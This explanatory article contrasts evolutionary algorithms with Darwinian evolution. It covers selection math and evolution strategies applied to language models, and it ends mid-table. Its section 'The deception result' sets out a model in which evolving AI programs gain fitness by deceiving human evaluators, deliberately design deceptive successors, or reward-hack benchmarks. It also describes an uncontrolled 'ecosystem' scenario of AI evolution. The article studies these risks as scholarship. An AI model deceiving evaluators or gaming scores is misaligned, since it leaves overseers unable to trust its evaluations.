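# Evolutionary methods in AI research and how they differ from Darwinian evolution

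## What natural selection requires and what evolutionary algorithms supply

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that repeatedly copies, varies and scores candidate solutions to a problem, keeping some for the next round. Universities use them to draw up timetables, companies use them to schedule crews, and AI researchers use them to improve neural networks, instructions for language models and whole pieces of software. The vocabulary (population, parent, mutation, fitness) comes from biology. Darwinian evolution is change in a population whose members reproduce, vary, pass on their variations and differ in reproductive success because of them. The two processes differ greatly despite the shared vocabulary. Organisms reproduce by their own activity and nobody sets them a goal, whereas in almost all evolutionary algorithms an outside program does the copying and people decide what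 counts as success.

The idea of evolutionary computation is about as old as the digital computer, and *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) says it may have arisen independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s. Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first experiments in 1953 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His organisms were whole numbers in a row of cells: a number n copied itself n cells to the right, or to the left if it was negative, and a collision between two numbers produced a mutation. Barricelli hoped to see digital life develop, but most of those who followed, up to the mid-1980s, wanted a tool for optimisation. In Germany in the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel devised the evolution strategy. *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017) points out that it at first used neither a population nor crossover, the mixing of two parents. John Holland,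 in the United States, was the first to recognise the importance of both, and the same history dates the true start of the field to his 1975 book on what are now called genetic algorithms.

### The conditions for natural selection

What would a process inside a computer need in order to count as natural selection? The usual answer comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, a summary that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited of all:

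1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in reproductive success: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more.

While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed how much these conditions leave out. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so genes and cultural traditions both qualify. They do not require a struggle over scarce resources, since two strains of bacteria in excess nutrient broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. They also do not require variation to be random, though in biology mutations do arise without regard to what an organism needs.

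Molecules can also meet the conditions for natural selection. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes, so the mutant spread without anyone scoring the molecules or choosing which to copy. Without the substance, both doubled every minute.

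The biologist John Maynard Smith defined a unit of evolution as any entity that has multiplication, variation and heredity. Such units evolve by natural selection if they also differ in fitness. *Evolvable Neuronal Paths* (Fernando, Vasas and colleagues, 2011) lists some examples: living organisms, certain immune cells, and the strings of ones and zeros in a genetic algorithm.

That last example matters. By Maynard Smith's definition, and by Lewontin's, a string of bits in an ordinary optimisation program qualifies as fully as a bacterium does. Both definitions describe a pattern in a population and leave open what machinery produces it. Anyone who wants to know how an evolutionary algorithm differs from life has to look at the machinery. (Some theorists doubt even that reproduction is necessary. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*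 presents a simulation in which units evolve by altering their surroundings, without having offspring. The doubt has little bearing on evolutionary algorithms, which copy things in every round.)

### How a machine could reproduce itself

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s what machinery self-reproduction needs. The obvious design, a machine that builds its own copy from a plan, leads to an infinite regress. The copy needs a plan too, so the plan would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another description, and so on.

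*From Idea to Reality* describes von Neumann's solution as three working units and an information tape. A building unit can construct any machine that a tape describes, a copying unit duplicates tapes, and a control unit coordinates the other two. To reproduce, the machine needs a tape that describes only these three units. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the control unit first starts the copying unit, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it. It then starts the building unit, which follows the tape's instructions to construct a new builder, copier and controller. Finally, the control unit attaches the duplicate tape to the new machine. The machine thus uses the tape both as instructions to follow and as raw text to copy. This avoids the regress because the copying unit does not need to interpret what it copies. Living cells similarly read DNA to make proteins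 and, separately, copy it for their descendants.

This arrangement also produces heredity. If the tape acquires an error, the machine builds an altered offspring and gives it the altered tape, so the grandchildren carry the change as well. Many such errors are fatal. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* works through the cases by adding a fourth unit, which has some function other than reproduction. Damage to the description of the builder, copier or controller produces a sterile machine, but a change that affects only the fourth unit leaves reproduction intact and passes to every later generation. Von Neumann wanted machines that could undergo heritable mutations and grow more complex over the generations, so he set crystals aside as trivial, even though they also make more of themselves as they grow. His detailed design took up roughly 200,000 cells of a simulated grid,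 and he never saw such a machine run. The first computer implementation, with some simplifications, appeared in 1995.

A replicator is an entity that takes part in making copies of itself which can in turn serve as originals. Its genome is the information that passes from parent to offspring, whether stored on a tape, in DNA or in a computer file. How far a replicator can evolve depends on how many different genomes it could have. Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished limited heredity, where a replicator has only a few possible stable forms, from unlimited heredity, where the number of forms is practically infinite. *A New Replicator* (Zachar and Szathmáry, 2010) draws this distinction by comparing the number of individuals alive, N, with the number of possible types, S. Heredity is limited if N is larger than S and unlimited otherwise.

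Whether heredity is unlimited depends on the size of the population. A string of four bits has 2⁴ = 16 possible types, so heredity is unlimited in a population of four strings but limited in a population of a hundred. A strand of DNA only 100 bases long has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, about 10⁶⁰, and no population will ever exhaust those. Barricelli ran into this limit early, with his first numbers, which reproduced and mutated but, he complained, would never become anything more complex than plain numbers. He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of a neighbour, and groups of numbers began to reproduce together. This greatly increased the possible variety. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) explains that n elements with only two states each can combine into 2ⁿ kinds of organism.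 However, a large space of possible genomes does not guarantee that evolution will keep finding new things in it, and many digital systems produce a burst of novelty and then settle down.

The lowest case on the scale is S = 1, a replicator that only makes exact copies. Selection can still act on a mixture of such replicators, since the kind that copies fastest may drive out the rest. Once it has, selection has no variation left to act on, because no new kind can arise.

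### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing* gives the general scheme behind all evolutionary algorithms. The program creates a population of candidates, usually at random, and scores each one with a fitness function that people write. It then repeatedly selects parents, produces varied offspring from them by mutation or crossover, scores the offspring, and replaces some or all of the old population. It stops when it finds a good enough solution or runs out of time.

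Fernando and colleagues illustrate natural selection with a population of four strings, one 0111 and three 0101. The same population can illustrate one turn of the loop. Suppose a programmer wants strings with as many ones as possible, so the fitness function counts the ones. The program chooses each parent by tournament: it draws two strings at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the higher score. The string 0111 wins any tournament in which it appears, which happens with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. Four tournaments will therefore pick it 1.75 times on average, compared with the one copy in the original population, and we can suppose that in this case it is picked twice.

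| Step | Result | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0111, 0101, 0101, 0101 | The program holds the strings in memory |
| Scoring | 3, 2, 2, 2 | The program applies a rule that a person wrote |
| Choice of parents | 0111, 0111, 0101, 0101 | The program runs four tournaments |
| Copying | 0111, 0111, 0101, 0101 | The program writes four new strings |
| Mutation | 1111, 0111, 0101, 0101 | The program flips one bit at random |
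| Replacement | 1111, 0111, 0101, 0101 | The program deletes the old generation |

Selection raised the average score from 2.25 to 2.5, and a lucky mutation raised it to 2.75. Crossover would have had no effect here, because the two kinds of string differ in only one position and swapping their ends produces the same two strings. After enough rounds, the population will consist mostly of 1111.

All of Lewontin's conditions hold in this example. The strings vary, the better ones leave more offspring, and the offspring resemble their parents. Yet the right-hand column has the same subject in every row. Nothing in the string 0111 copies anything, and if someone stops the program, the strings stay in memory unchanged. The direction of change also comes from outside. Eiben and Schoenauer note that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm has.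 If the programmer had counted zeros instead, the same loop would have filled the population with 0000.

Planners often optimise bus timetables with genetic algorithms. A candidate might be a list of departure times, scored by the minutes that passengers spend waiting. Over many generations the timetables get better. But Hintze (2026) observes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a timetable is not alive, and that selection improves it without making it able to replicate itself.

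Nothing replicates entirely by itself, as Hintze grants. Viruses borrow nearly all their machinery from the cells they infect, humans need a mate and a supply of amino acids, and Spiegelman's RNA needed an enzyme that the experimenters provided. Since all of these need outside help, the timetable must be disqualified by the kind of help it gets. The enzyme in the test tube treated every molecule by the same chemical rules, and some molecules multiplied faster because of their own structure. The program in a genetic algorithm inspects the scores, picks out candidates, and copies and alters them itself.

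### Five questions to ask of an evolving system

In AI research the candidates are rarely strings of four bits. Researchers have evolved weights, the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a neural network behaves. Fine-tuning also changes weights, by training a finished model further for a narrower purpose. Other work involves language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers have evolved prompts, the text that a user or a program gives a language model to work from. They have also evolved the code of agents, which join a language model to tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out tasks in steps. In some work a language model is itself the mutation operator and proposes the edits. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, provides a ready-made fitness function.

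Five questions sort these systems better than the bare word "evolution" does:

1. What does the system copy?
2. What does the copying?
3. Where does the variation come from?
4. Do offspring inherit the variation?
5. What decides which candidates reproduce?

A system can resemble natural evolution on one of these questions and differ from it on another. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) classifies farm animals as combining artificial selection with natural reproduction. The farmer decides which cattle breed, but the cattle reproduce by themselves. A timetable evolved by a program is also selected artificially (the fifth question), but it does not reproduce by itself (the second). This difference matters if control ever lapses, because cattle that escape go on reproducing and a timetable without its program does not.

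Birds' nests fail for a different reason. They multiply when birds do, but the heritable information is in the bird, so an accidental improvement to one nest does not normally appear in the next. Unlike a timetable, a language model that copies its own weight file does replicate itself, but Hintze points out that a file copy is exact. Without variation, the fourth question does not apply, and the model replicates without evolving.

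Software may well vary in more ways than living organisms do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, expects that evolving AI systems could pass on traits acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for useful changes to arise by chance. Both are consistent with Lewontin's conditions.

People worried about safety have focused most on the fifth question. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry addressed it in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (abstract reproduced by The Living Library). They define evolvable AI (eAI) as AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and describe two settings in which this could happen. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as they do in farming and in every ordinary evolutionary algorithm. In the ecosystem scenario,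 selection arises from an open environment and nobody controls reproduction. Fitness is then emergent, meaning that an entity leaves many copies because of how it fares among users, rivals and machines, rather than because of a score someone wrote in advance. *Reply to Boudry*, a later letter by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), calls this second setting one of "uncontrolled evolution".

The two scenarios are the ends of a range. They differ in both who sets the criteria and who controls the copying, but these can vary separately. A popular song falls between the two scenarios because people do all of the copying and could stop at any time, yet nobody wrote a fitness function to determine which songs spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but think regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds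 for when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

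## Mathematical models of selection, copying errors and self-designed descendants

Lewontin's three conditions are enough for natural selection to act, but they do not determine whether or how much a population's average will change. That also depends on how closely offspring resemble their parents. AI systems may differ greatly from organisms in this respect, because an AI system's offspring can differ from it by design.

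### The Price equation

Around 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, derived an equation that splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it like this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the value of some trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from parents to offspring. A parent's relative fitness, w, is the number of its offspring divided by the average number. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive when parents with high values of the trait leave more offspring than others do. For each parent, Δz is the average trait value of its offspring minus its own. The transmission term, E(wΔz), averages these differences, giving more weight to parents with more offspring.

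In a population of four agents, two check their work before answering (trait value z = 1) and two do not (z = 0). The agents that check leave three offspring each, and the others leave one each. The average is two, so the relative fitnesses w are 1.5 and 0.5. The covariance of w and z is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or 0.75 − (1 × 0.5) = 0.25. With perfect copying the transmission term is zero, so the mean trait value rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. A direct count gives the same result, since six of the eight offspring check their work.

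If a third of the offspring of the trait-1 parents lose the trait, Δz is −1/3 for each of those two parents. The transmission term is then 2 × 1.5 × (−1/3) / 4 = −0.25, which exactly cancels the effect of selection. The careful agents still leave three times as many offspring as the careless ones, but the mean stays at 0.5 as long as the reproduction and loss rates don't change.

Transmission can also raise the mean. When every agent leaves two offspring, there is no selection. If a designer then gives the trait to half of the offspring whose parents lacked it, the mean again reaches 0.75.

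| Case | Offspring | Selection term | Transmission term | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copying | 1, 1, 3, 3 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A third of the trait-1 offspring lose the trait | 1, 1, 3, 3 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| A designer gives the trait to half of the trait-0 offspring | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.75 |

The equation follows from definitions alone, so it predicts nothing. Critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that explanation. On this view, the equation is useful because it defines selection for any population, living or not.

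In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because DNA is copied in the same way whatever it encodes and mutations arise without regard to function. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that human culture is different. He illustrates this with simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each learner draws on five teachers. In the first version, learners prefer teachers with simple songs. In the second, they choose teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, they prefer teachers with complicated songs but forget so much that the songs get simpler anyway. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical, although selection favours simplicity in the first version, is absent from the second and opposes simplicity in the third.

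A trend towards some trait is therefore weak evidence that selection favours the trait. This matters for AI systems that use a language model as the mutation operator. Any improvement the model makes by editing a prompt to improve it comes through transmission, while selection happens when the surrounding program keeps the prompts with the best scores. Nettle associates directed change during transmission with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who held that organisms change to meet a felt need, and reserves "Darwinian" for cases where selection produces much of the design.

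The Price equation also helps explain an older result, the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930. When the trait is fitness itself, its covariance with fitness is its variance, which is 0.25 for the four agents. If offspring fully inherit their parents' fitness, the average number of offspring rises by 25% in a generation, from 2 to (2 × 1 + 6 × 3) / 8 = 2.5.

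Fisher's theorem is more precise than this example. It equates the increase in mean fitness due to natural selection with the *genetic* variance in fitness. *The Price Equation Program* separates the variance into a part due to an inherited gene and a part due to the environment, and only the inherited part carries over to offspring. If the two successful agents had done well only because they ran on faster machines, the variance would be the same but their offspring would gain nothing. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that mean fitness will rise, since harmful mutations or a worsening environment can outweigh the gain from selection.

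### The error threshold

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how much copying error a population can bear. Suppose a genome has L sites and each is miscopied with probability u. The share of offspring that are exact copies of their parent, called the copy fidelity, is then Q = (1 − u)ᴸ. For 1,000 sites and an error rate of 0.001 per site, Q is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Copies contain one error on average, but some have several and others have none.

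Let the best type leave σ times as many offspring as any other type. Only σQ of them are exact copies, so the best type can hold its place only if σQ is greater than 1. In this case σ must exceed 1/0.37, or about 2.7. A type that is merely twice as good as its rivals produces 0.74 exact copies of itself for every offspring of theirs, and it dwindles away despite being the best. A type that is four times as good does survive. It settles at a share of (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1), which is about 16%, with mutants making up the rest. (Both results ignore the rare mutation that happens to restore the best type.)

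| Sites | Error rate per site | Exact copies | Advantage the best type needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 90% | 1.1-fold |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 37% | 2.7-fold |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 14% | 7.4-fold |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.005% | about 22,000-fold |

The required advantage grows exponentially with length, which led Eigen to a paradox about the origin of life. Without enzymes to correct errors, a self-copying molecule could have only about 100 sites, but a molecule that encodes such enzymes must be much longer. Later measurements on RNA enzymes suggested lower error rates and a limit of 7,000 or 8,000 sites, which may be enough for rudimentary correction. Modern cells correct far more errors. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich give a raw error rate for DNA copying of about one in 100,000, which proofreading and repair reduce to at most about one in ten billion per generation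 in cells with a nucleus.

The threshold is less severe than it appears from the table, for two reasons. L counts only the sites where an error matters, so a long genome may behave like a short one if errors at many of its sites have no effect. The calculation also assumes that mutants keep reproducing. If most errors are fatal, the damaged copies cannot displace the intact ones, although a population that loses too many offspring may die out.

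### Selection on the mutation rate

Accurate copying is an advantage in itself. If two otherwise equal types each have 1,000 sites, the one with an error rate of 0.0001 per site makes nearly two and a half times as many exact copies as the one with an error rate of 0.001. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to favour the more accurate copier. In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why, then, selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero.

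*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists two opposing forces that favor higher mutation rates. A gene that raises the mutation rate will occasionally produce a beneficial mutation and spread along with it. The proofreading and repair needed for accurate copying also take time and energy.

The biologist Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis is a further explanation that needs neither force. In a finite population, some genes spread or vanish by luck, which biologists call drift. As the mutation rate falls, each further improvement in copying accuracy prevents fewer harmful mutations and so raises fitness less. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* calculates that eventually a gene for better accuracy is no more likely to take over than a gene with no effect, whose chance is 1/N in a population of N. In a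 population of 1,000, selection has almost no effect on an improvement that raises fitness by one part in a million.

The hypothesis implies that larger populations should have lower mutation rates, which is broadly true. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal*, rates differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between single-celled organisms with huge populations and vertebrates with small ones, but population size less clearly explains the differences among mammals. Experiments show that rates can evolve quickly in either direction. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes asexual populations in which experimenters had deleted an entire repair system. Some evolved lower mutation rates by other means, which suggests that organisms have unused capacity for accuracy.

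Few of these obstacles apply to software. A computer can copy a file exactly using almost no extra resources, so neither the demands of accurate copying nor drift has to keep the error rate above zero. Selection could then drive self-copying programs to stop mutating, as populations of self-reproducing language models have done in experiments.

### Harris's model of self-designed descendants

In 2026 Harris published a mathematical model of AI programs that design their own descendants, a process that random copying errors describe poorly. In the model, people control a fitness function that allocates resources and so determines how many descendants each program has.

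Models of biological evolution usually let mutation wander at random over a fixed set of genomes, where a change and its reversal are about equally likely. Harris replaces the random walk with a directed tree of possible designs. Every program except the root has one parent, branches lead only away from the root, and no lineage returns to a design it has left. The amount of program m in the next generation is

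y′(m) = p(n→m) × f(n) × y(n)

where n is the parent of m, y(n) is the amount of n in the population now, f(n) is its fitness, and p(n→m) is the probability that n designs m. The model places no restriction on these probabilities. A program may design brilliant successors or hopeless ones.

For this reason fitness need not rise. Suppose a population is half program A, with fitness 3, and half program B, with fitness 1, so mean fitness is 2. Every program A designs has fitness 0.5, and every program B designs has fitness 1. A leaves three-quarters of the next generation, whose mean fitness is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. In Price's terms, selection contributes +0.5 to the change in mean fitness and transmission contributes −1.875. Selection favours A for its own high fitness, even though the programs it designs are less fit than B's. Harris shows that on some trees fitness can keep falling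 to arbitrarily low values.

A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the factor by which its whole line of descent multiplies per generation, averaged over many generations. A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because its line is part of the ancestor's line. If these averages converge, any branch with a lower exponent than the root shrinks towards zero as a share of the population, even if it does well for a while.

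Harris considers two conditions that might make fitness increase, each with a fixed probability η. Under η-preservation, every program has at least probability η of producing a descendant no less fit than itself. If f* is the upper limit of the fitness that designs on the tree can reach, the running geometric mean of population fitness then has a long-run lower bound of ηf*. With η = 0.1 and f* = 10, this bound is only 1, and mean fitness can still rise and fall forever.

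The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to produce a locked copy of itself with probability at least η. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies. If reachable fitness is also bounded, meaning that f* is finite, the population's fitness concentrates near f*.

The same numbers, η = 0.1 and f* = 10, illustrate the proof. One pool contains all locked copies with fitness above 9.5, and the other contains everything else. An unlocked program with fitness above 9.5 sends at least a tenth of its offspring into the locked pool, so at most 0.9 × 10 = 9 of them remain outside. Programs with fitness of 9.5 or less multiply by at most 9.5. The outside pool therefore grows by a factor of at most 9.5 per generation. A locked copy with fitness 9.8 multiplies by 9.8 per generation, so after 100 generations its descendants have grown by a factor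 of at least 22 relative to the outside pool. The locked pool therefore takes over, and the same argument works for cut-offs arbitrarily close to 10.

This guarantee holds even if nearly all the programs' designs fail, provided that some designs near the limit appear and copies of them persist. It also implies that innovation becomes rare, since almost the whole population ends up as locked copies.

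The argument fails if fitness has no bound. A new design may be so fit that it outweighs every locked copy made before it, while most of its own offspring have no fitness. If this keeps happening, a large share of the population can be useless at any time even as mean fitness reaches new highs. Harris leaves open whether the mean must eventually stay high or can keep returning to low levels.

Fitness is also different from usefulness to people. If a program's expected usefulness is bounded and depends smoothly on its fitness, then average usefulness converges along with fitness. But if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, average usefulness may not converge even when average fitness is high.

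### The deception result

Harris then divides fitness into two parts, f = f_C + f_D, where f_C comes from genuine capability and f_D from deceiving the human evaluators. A program can have any combination of the two, and they evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, both parts converge to their maximum.

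To see why, suppose that capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, so the maximum total is 13. Once the population's average reaches 12.9, deception must contribute at least 2.9 of it, because capability can contribute at most 10. Even if deception could add only 0.1, the population would still converge to the full 0.1, though perhaps very slowly.

Harris concludes that judging programs by objective criteria, such as automatic scores on a benchmark, could remove selection for deceiving human evaluators. It would not prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

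Of the models' assumptions, the single parent is the most obvious simplification of AI development today. Harris acknowledges that the tree excludes recombination, merged codebases and partial reuse of earlier systems. Boudry and Friederich observe that AI developers share innovations freely across lineages, which mixes the lines of descent. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), in which AI agents designed new language models, partly fits the single-parent assumption. When the system selected designs by fitness, the record of parents and offspring formed a tree in which many designs descended from a few good ones. Without that selection, the links were closer to random. But the tree recorded only parents and left out other designs that the agents received as random references. Nettle's doubt about culture applies here too, because when a design has a great many sources, its parents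 are hard to identify and fitness is hard to define.

Locking is partly realistic, since weight files copy exactly and developers can keep old versions. But the theorem holds only if locked copies keep multiplying at an undiminished rate, and a model in storage has no offspring. Harris also gives each program a fixed fitness, whereas an old model's success usually depends on what else is available. The model leaves out strategic interaction between lineages and people's responses to what the programs do. Evaluators who learned to recognise a deceptive trick would lower f_D, possibly below zero. Boudry and Friederich similarly argue that deceptive selfishness could evolve gradually only if it built up over many generations without designers ever selecting effectively against it.

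The independence assumption may also fail. Capable systems might be better at deceiving, which would strengthen the result. If deception instead used resources that capability needed, no program could have the maximum of both, and the population might settle on a mixture or on no deception. The results also apply only in the limit of infinitely many generations. An automated search can produce hundreds of designs in one experiment, but companies have released far fewer generations of flagship models.

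These objections apply mainly to the claim that deception reaches its maximum. The Price equation supports a weaker claim that doesn't depend on the tree or the locking. Whenever more deceptive systems leave more descendants, the selection term for deception is positive. Whether deception then increases depends on transmission, including whatever developers do to train it out of each new generation.

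### Degrees of being Darwinian

A population whose members plan their own offspring satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but it is an odd example of Darwinian evolution. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith deals with odd examples by making it a matter of degree. His "Darwinian spaces" locate each population along several dimensions, of which O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five:

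- Fidelity of heredity (H): how closely offspring resemble parents.
- Abundance of variation (V): how much the members differ.
- Competitive interaction (α): how far one member's reproduction comes at the expense of another's.
- Continuity of the fitness landscape (C): whether small changes in form make small changes in fitness.
- Dependence on intrinsic character (S): whether success follows from a member's own features, such as the length of its limbs, or from accidents, such as a lightning strike.

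Populations with enough H, C and S are paradigm cases and can evolve new and useful structures. Other populations are minimal or marginal cases. For example, a population beyond Eigen's error threshold has low H, and an AI model that spreads only because its owner advertises heavily has low S.

O'Connor doubts that a single number can capture some of these dimensions. A landscape that is half flat and half rugged could have the same average continuity as one that is moderately smooth everywhere, yet populations would evolve very differently on the two. Computer code may well be like the first landscape, since many edits change nothing and others stop the program from running. Godfrey-Smith responds to such worries by using only rough scores of high, intermediate and low, and by treating the space as an aid to thought.

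Reproduction comes in degrees too. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from three criteria: a new individual appears, particular existing individuals are its main cause, and it is of the same kind as them. Hundreds of aspen trees can grow from one root system, and biologists disagree about whether a new trunk is offspring or growth. In AI, further training that overwrites a model's weights resembles growth, while training a separate copy resembles reproduction. A model that writes a successor with an entirely different architecture meets the causal criterion, but it is debatable whether the two are of the same kind.

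For a designer with foresight, the most useful dimensions are three that Godfrey-Smith proposed for human culture at a 2014 meeting, described in *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*. They are comprehension (how well those involved understand what they are doing), centralisation (how far one authority directs the change) and saltation (how large the jumps are). Change is more Darwinian when all three are low. A rough placing might look like this:

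| | Comprehension | Centralisation | Saltation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in broth | None | Low | Low |
| Bit strings in a genetic algorithm | None in the mutations, some in the fitness function | High | Low |
| AI systems with a foresighted designer | High | High in one laboratory, lower among many rivals | Often high |

A designer with foresight, whether a person or an AI system, is therefore far from the Darwinian corner on comprehension and usually on saltation. Boudry and Friederich consider this directedness the most important difference between AI development and paradigm cases of natural selection, and they use it to argue that AI evolution resembles the domestication of animals. Centralisation can vary separately. If many AI systems designed their own successors and competed for users with nobody in charge, comprehension would be high and centralisation low.

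Foresight can also speed up a change that blind selection would make slowly. Harris's deception result does not require foresight. Even if programs varied their successors' deception strategies at random, differences in reproduction could increase deception. But the model also allows programs to design deceptive successors on purpose. A program that could predict the evaluators' judgements, and aimed to get its successors through evaluation, could build deception into the next generation directly.

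## Experiments that evolve neural networks and their training

Neuroevolution applies evolutionary algorithms to neural networks. Most networks learn instead by gradient descent, in which the training program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the network's score, then moves all the weights slightly in the helpful direction. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate these effects, works only if the score changes smoothly with the weights. An evolutionary algorithm needs only the score, so it can also work on features that can't be varied smoothly, such as a network's wiring or the rule by which it learns.

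In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, a method that evolves the wiring and weights of small neural networks at the same time. Crossover is difficult for networks because two parents can do the same job with differently arranged neurons, and combining half of each may produce a network that does nothing useful. NEAT gives every new connection a number that offspring inherit, which the program uses to line up matching parts of the two parents.

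### Evolution strategies

Rechenberg's original evolution strategy made one offspring at a time and kept whichever of parent and offspring scored higher. The method that AI researchers now call evolution strategies (ES) treats offspring quite differently. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. In each round, a program makes N offspring by adding random noise to all the parent's weights. It scores them and then moves the parent according to this formula:

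θ_new = θ + (α / Nσ) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the parent's list of weights, εᵢ is the noise for offspring i (random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1), σ sets the size of the noise, Fᵢ is the offspring's score and α sets the size of the step.

The case of a single weight shows why this formula estimates a gradient. If the noise is small, an offspring's score is about F(θ) + σgε, where g is the slope of the score at θ. Multiplying this by ε and averaging over many offspring removes the first term, because ε averages 0, and turns the second into σg, because ε² averages 1. Dividing by σ leaves g. When there are many weights, their noise is independent, so the effects of the other weights also average out and the formula estimates every slope at once. If the score jumps as the weights change, the formula estimates the slope of a smoothed score, which is the average score of offspring scattered around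 the parent.

Suppose the parent scores 10, the slope is 3, and two offspring differ from the parent by +0.1 and −0.1. They score 10.3 and 9.7, and the estimate is (10.3 − 9.7) / (2 × 0.1) = 3. Now suppose the score curves downward and equals 10 + 3x − 50x², where x is the difference from the parent. The offspring score 9.8 and 9.2, both worse than the parent, but the estimate is still 3. With α = 0.01, the parent moves by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 and its score rises to 10.045.

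Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues found the same thing in real training runs (*The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, 2026). They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles with 30 offspring per round. Partway through training, the share of offspring that beat the parent fell to about zero, yet the parent kept improving. Averaging all 30 also worked better than taking an equally small step towards the best one. With less noise, more offspring beat the parent but the parent improved more slowly, because small irregularities in the score hid the differences between good and bad directions. Natural selection has no equivalent, because a population would get worse if every newborn organism were less fit than its parents.

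In ES, offspring never become parents. The program keeps only each offspring's score and discards the offspring itself. Heredity therefore runs in a single line from each parent to the next, and there are no lasting lineages to compete. The program usually measures scores relative to the average, so below-average offspring contribute negatively and the parent moves away from them. This makes it hard to count the new parent as the child of all 30 offspring.

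The offspring do not need to exist at the same time. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the program created each offspring by adding noise to a model in memory, tested it, and then subtracted the noise. Between the test and the update, the program kept only the offspring's score and the seed from which it could regenerate the noise.

### Evolution strategies on large language models

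Before 2025, researchers had applied ES directly only to networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues used it to train all the weights of seven language models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion weights each. They compared it with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned a reward more likely. The most widely used version, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. They tested both methods on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better of two GRPO set-ups.

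Other groups have since made the same comparison. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested two small models on four tasks and found GRPO ahead in seven of the eight cases, usually by three or four points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found ES slightly ahead on all four of their tasks when it ran for 300 rounds. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, gave both methods the same hardware and time, and ES won. All four groups used Countdown:

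| Study | Model | ES accuracy | GRPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 53.0% | 56.4% |
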